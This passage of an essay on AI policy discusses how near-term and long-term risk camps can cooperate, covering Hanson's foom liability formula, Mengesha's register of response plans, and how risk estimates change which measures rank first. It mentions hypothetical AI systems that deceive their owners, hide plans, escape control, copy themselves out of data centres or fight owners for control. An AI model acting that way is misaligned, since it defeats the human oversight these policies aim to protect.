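In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh called for researchers to bridge near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone then objected to the labels themselves. As Stix and Maas summarise their argument, "near-term" and "long-term" conflate how capable the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. These can vary independently. Someone may worry about an extreme harm from today's systems, such as help with a biological weapon, or about a mild harm from much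 more advanced ones. Two people who differ on one of these points may agree on the other three.

Stix and Maas use the history of older technologies to argue for cooperation. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced a complicated subject to two hostile positions, and the field missed a chance to influence policy. In the 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems stayed united behind concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. These are only a few cases, and the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to sign. But the scientists' example shows that people can be effective together by being precise about what they want a government to do.

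### Making near misses expensive

The economist Robin Hanson, who is less worried than many about sudden AI doom, doesn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. In *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias, he proposes a rule for "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that its owners notice nothing wrong until they can no longer stop it.

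Hanson argues that this disaster requires so many things to happen that near misses should be much more common. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and get caught, or escape its owners but be unable to do much damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would take precautions that also made the full disaster less likely.

His rule uses strict liability, which means that owners pay for the harm however careful they were, as the owner of a pet tiger does. The damages are

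*D = (M + H) × F^N.*

*H* is the harm to the victims, and *N* is the number of warning signs that helped to cause it. Hanson lists eight: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had owners who monitored it negligently, underwent a large change in values, fought its owners for control, or stole property. Lawmakers choose *M*, a fixed extra charge, and *F*, a multiplier greater than one.

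Suppose an AI causes $10 million of harm, *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3. With no warning signs, the owner pays $11 million. With three, the owner pays 27 times as much, or $297 million. With all eight, the owner pays about $72 billion. Owners would also have to carry insurance, since a bankrupt company can't pay.

If the risk is small, near misses should be rare and insurance cheap. If it is large, companies have a strong reason to make their systems safer. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, said the rule could help if governments enforced it worldwide.

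The proposal still depends partly on the argument about probability. With a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 3, the largest bill in the example falls from $72 billion to about $280 million. People who expect near misses to lead to extinction will want the higher figure, which others will call ruinous. Hanson accepts that people would still have to argue about the two numbers, but that is a narrower dispute than whether to regulate at all.

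A company that would have to pay many times the actual damage would also have a strong reason to hide what happened. The rule could therefore undermine the incident reports that Kapoor and Narayanan want, unless whistleblowers were well protected and the penalty for concealment was even higher. The rule also gives companies little experience to learn from if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

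### When prevention fails

Most company safety policies aim to stop a dangerous model from being built or released. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI, argues that they neglect what should happen if this doesn't work. Suppose safeguards stop 99 out of every 100 dangerous incidents. Over 100 independent incidents, the chance that they stop all of them is

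*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,*

so there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

He suggests a public register of response plans. A government body would describe scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but can't improve itself further. AI companies, cloud providers, power companies and agencies would each file what they would do and what resources they'd commit. The body would run drills and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut down a data centre. Companies might put down a bond that they lose if they don't act as promised.

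Other dangerous fields have similar arrangements. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators use a common scale to describe accidents so that nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency.

Mengesha also explains why this work gets too little money even when most people agree it is useful. A company that delays a product or keeps staff on standby pays the full cost, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Uncertainty about the danger makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players stopped investing enough in a common defence when they didn't know where the threshold for disaster was, even though they would all have preferred to cooperate.

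The register is useful for cyberattacks and failures of widely used software even if AI risk is small. If the risk is large, the register is useful mainly for disasters that leave someone able to respond. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk. A plan for shutting down data centres might stop an AI that has only just escaped, but it can't help people who have already been killed. The register is therefore a more convincing answer to catastrophic risk than to extinction.

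### How such agreements break down

People who support the same policy for different reasons may not have agreed on what to do next. Kapoor and Kokotajlo both want independent audits. If an auditor finds that a model can copy itself to other computers, one may want the company to repair its security while the other wants it to stop training. They can reduce this problem by agreeing on the response before the test, as in the promises described earlier, but that requires agreement on much more than an audit.

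A measure's drawbacks can change too. Keeping AI away from critical decisions does little harm while people do the job better. If AI became much better than people at running a power grid, the same rule would mean more blackouts, and a sceptic might decide to drop it. *AI 2027* leaves room to hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe, and so might also support changing the rule, but at a different time.

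Stix and Maas acknowledge other ways such agreements can fail. Two sides that settle quickly on a policy may never have the conversation that would have led them to a better one. They may also agree only on a phrase, such as "responsible AI development", which each company can then define for itself. A requirement to pass particular safety tests before a product goes on sale is harder to negotiate but much harder to evade. Stix and Maas think an agreement on vague principles can be worse than none, because it discourages further debate without changing what anyone does.

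Sceptics may also reject a mild rule because they expect a severe one to follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that people who want to restrict AI companies should say exactly where they would stop, because otherwise the government's powers could keep growing as AI improves. It notes that American officials once tried to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking. Supporters of a mild rule could address this worry by giving the rule an expiry date, though people worried about AI risk would then have to win the argument again to renew it.

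Even sincere agreement may not lead to action. In May 2026, six months after the *Common Ground* paper, Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a political system in which too many people can block a law. Resilience is hard to achieve in such a system because legislators, agencies, hospitals and businesses all have to act.

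### What still depends on the size of the risk

A measure can be worth its cost at every estimate of the risk and still be far too weak if the highest estimates are right. If the $5 billion measure works as hoped, it cuts the risk by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09% on the sceptic's estimate or from 25% to 22.5% on a high one. The sceptic may be content to stop there, but nobody who believed the higher estimate would think a 22.5% risk was low enough. The Federation of American Scientists therefore says that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

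Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe involving billions of lives would imply vastly higher spending and might justify halting AI development. They use this as a reason to distrust the estimates. It is just as good a reason to think that robust measures can't replace the argument about the risk, because someone who believes in a 1% risk has no reason to stop at measures that a sceptic would also accept.

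A long pause is the clearest case of a measure that makes sense only if the risk is large enough. Suppose it costs $1 trillion in lost benefits. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should oppose the pause even if it would remove the entire risk, because that would save only $100 billion on average. Someone at 3% should support it only if it would remove more than a third of the risk, while for someone at 25%, removing a twenty-fifth is enough. A better estimate of how much risk the pause would remove could lead the person at 3% to support or oppose it, but the other two would still disagree across a wide range of estimates. Budgets as large as the 8% of national income from Jones's model divide people in the same way.

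Whether limits on open models make sense depends on how large the risk is and on whether limits would raise or lower it, which is disputed. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if only a few companies could build powerful AI, every product would share the same weaknesses, like the Microsoft Windows computers that worms spread through in the 2000s. They also argue that only those companies' staff would have the access needed to study the dangers. If they are right, a higher p(doom) is a stronger reason to keep models open.

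Others expect limits to help for a while. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, writes that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching today's best model soon becomes much cheaper. She therefore thinks that preventing the spread of dangerous abilities is the wrong basis for policy over more than a couple of years. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months. A short delay could still be valuable if hospitals and software makers use it to repair their systems. If they don't, the limit still has its drawbacks, and they are exposed to the same attack a few months later.

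### Which agreed measure comes first?

People who support the same measures may still rank them differently. Suppose a government is considering two $1 billion proposals but has enough specialists for only one this year. Protecting hospitals from cyberattacks would bring $15 billion in ordinary benefits and remove a thousandth of the risk of a $100 trillion AI catastrophe. Auditing companies that use AI to improve AI would bring $2 billion in ordinary benefits and remove a hundredth of that risk.

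| Estimate of the risk | Total benefit of protecting hospitals | Total benefit of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $15.1 billion | $3 billion |
| 3% | $18 billion | $32 billion |
| 25% | $40 billion | $252 billion |

Both proposals are worth far more than they cost at every estimate of the risk, so all three people can vote for both. But the same few specialists can't do both jobs at once, so the distraction argument applies here. The hospitals should come first if the risk is below about 1.4%, and the audits if it is above that.

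The government can sometimes remove the conflict by spending more. Training more specialists is another measure all three people could support, because it would let the government start both projects sooner. But training takes time, and someone who expects superintelligence within two years will want to know who will do the audits until the new specialists are ready.
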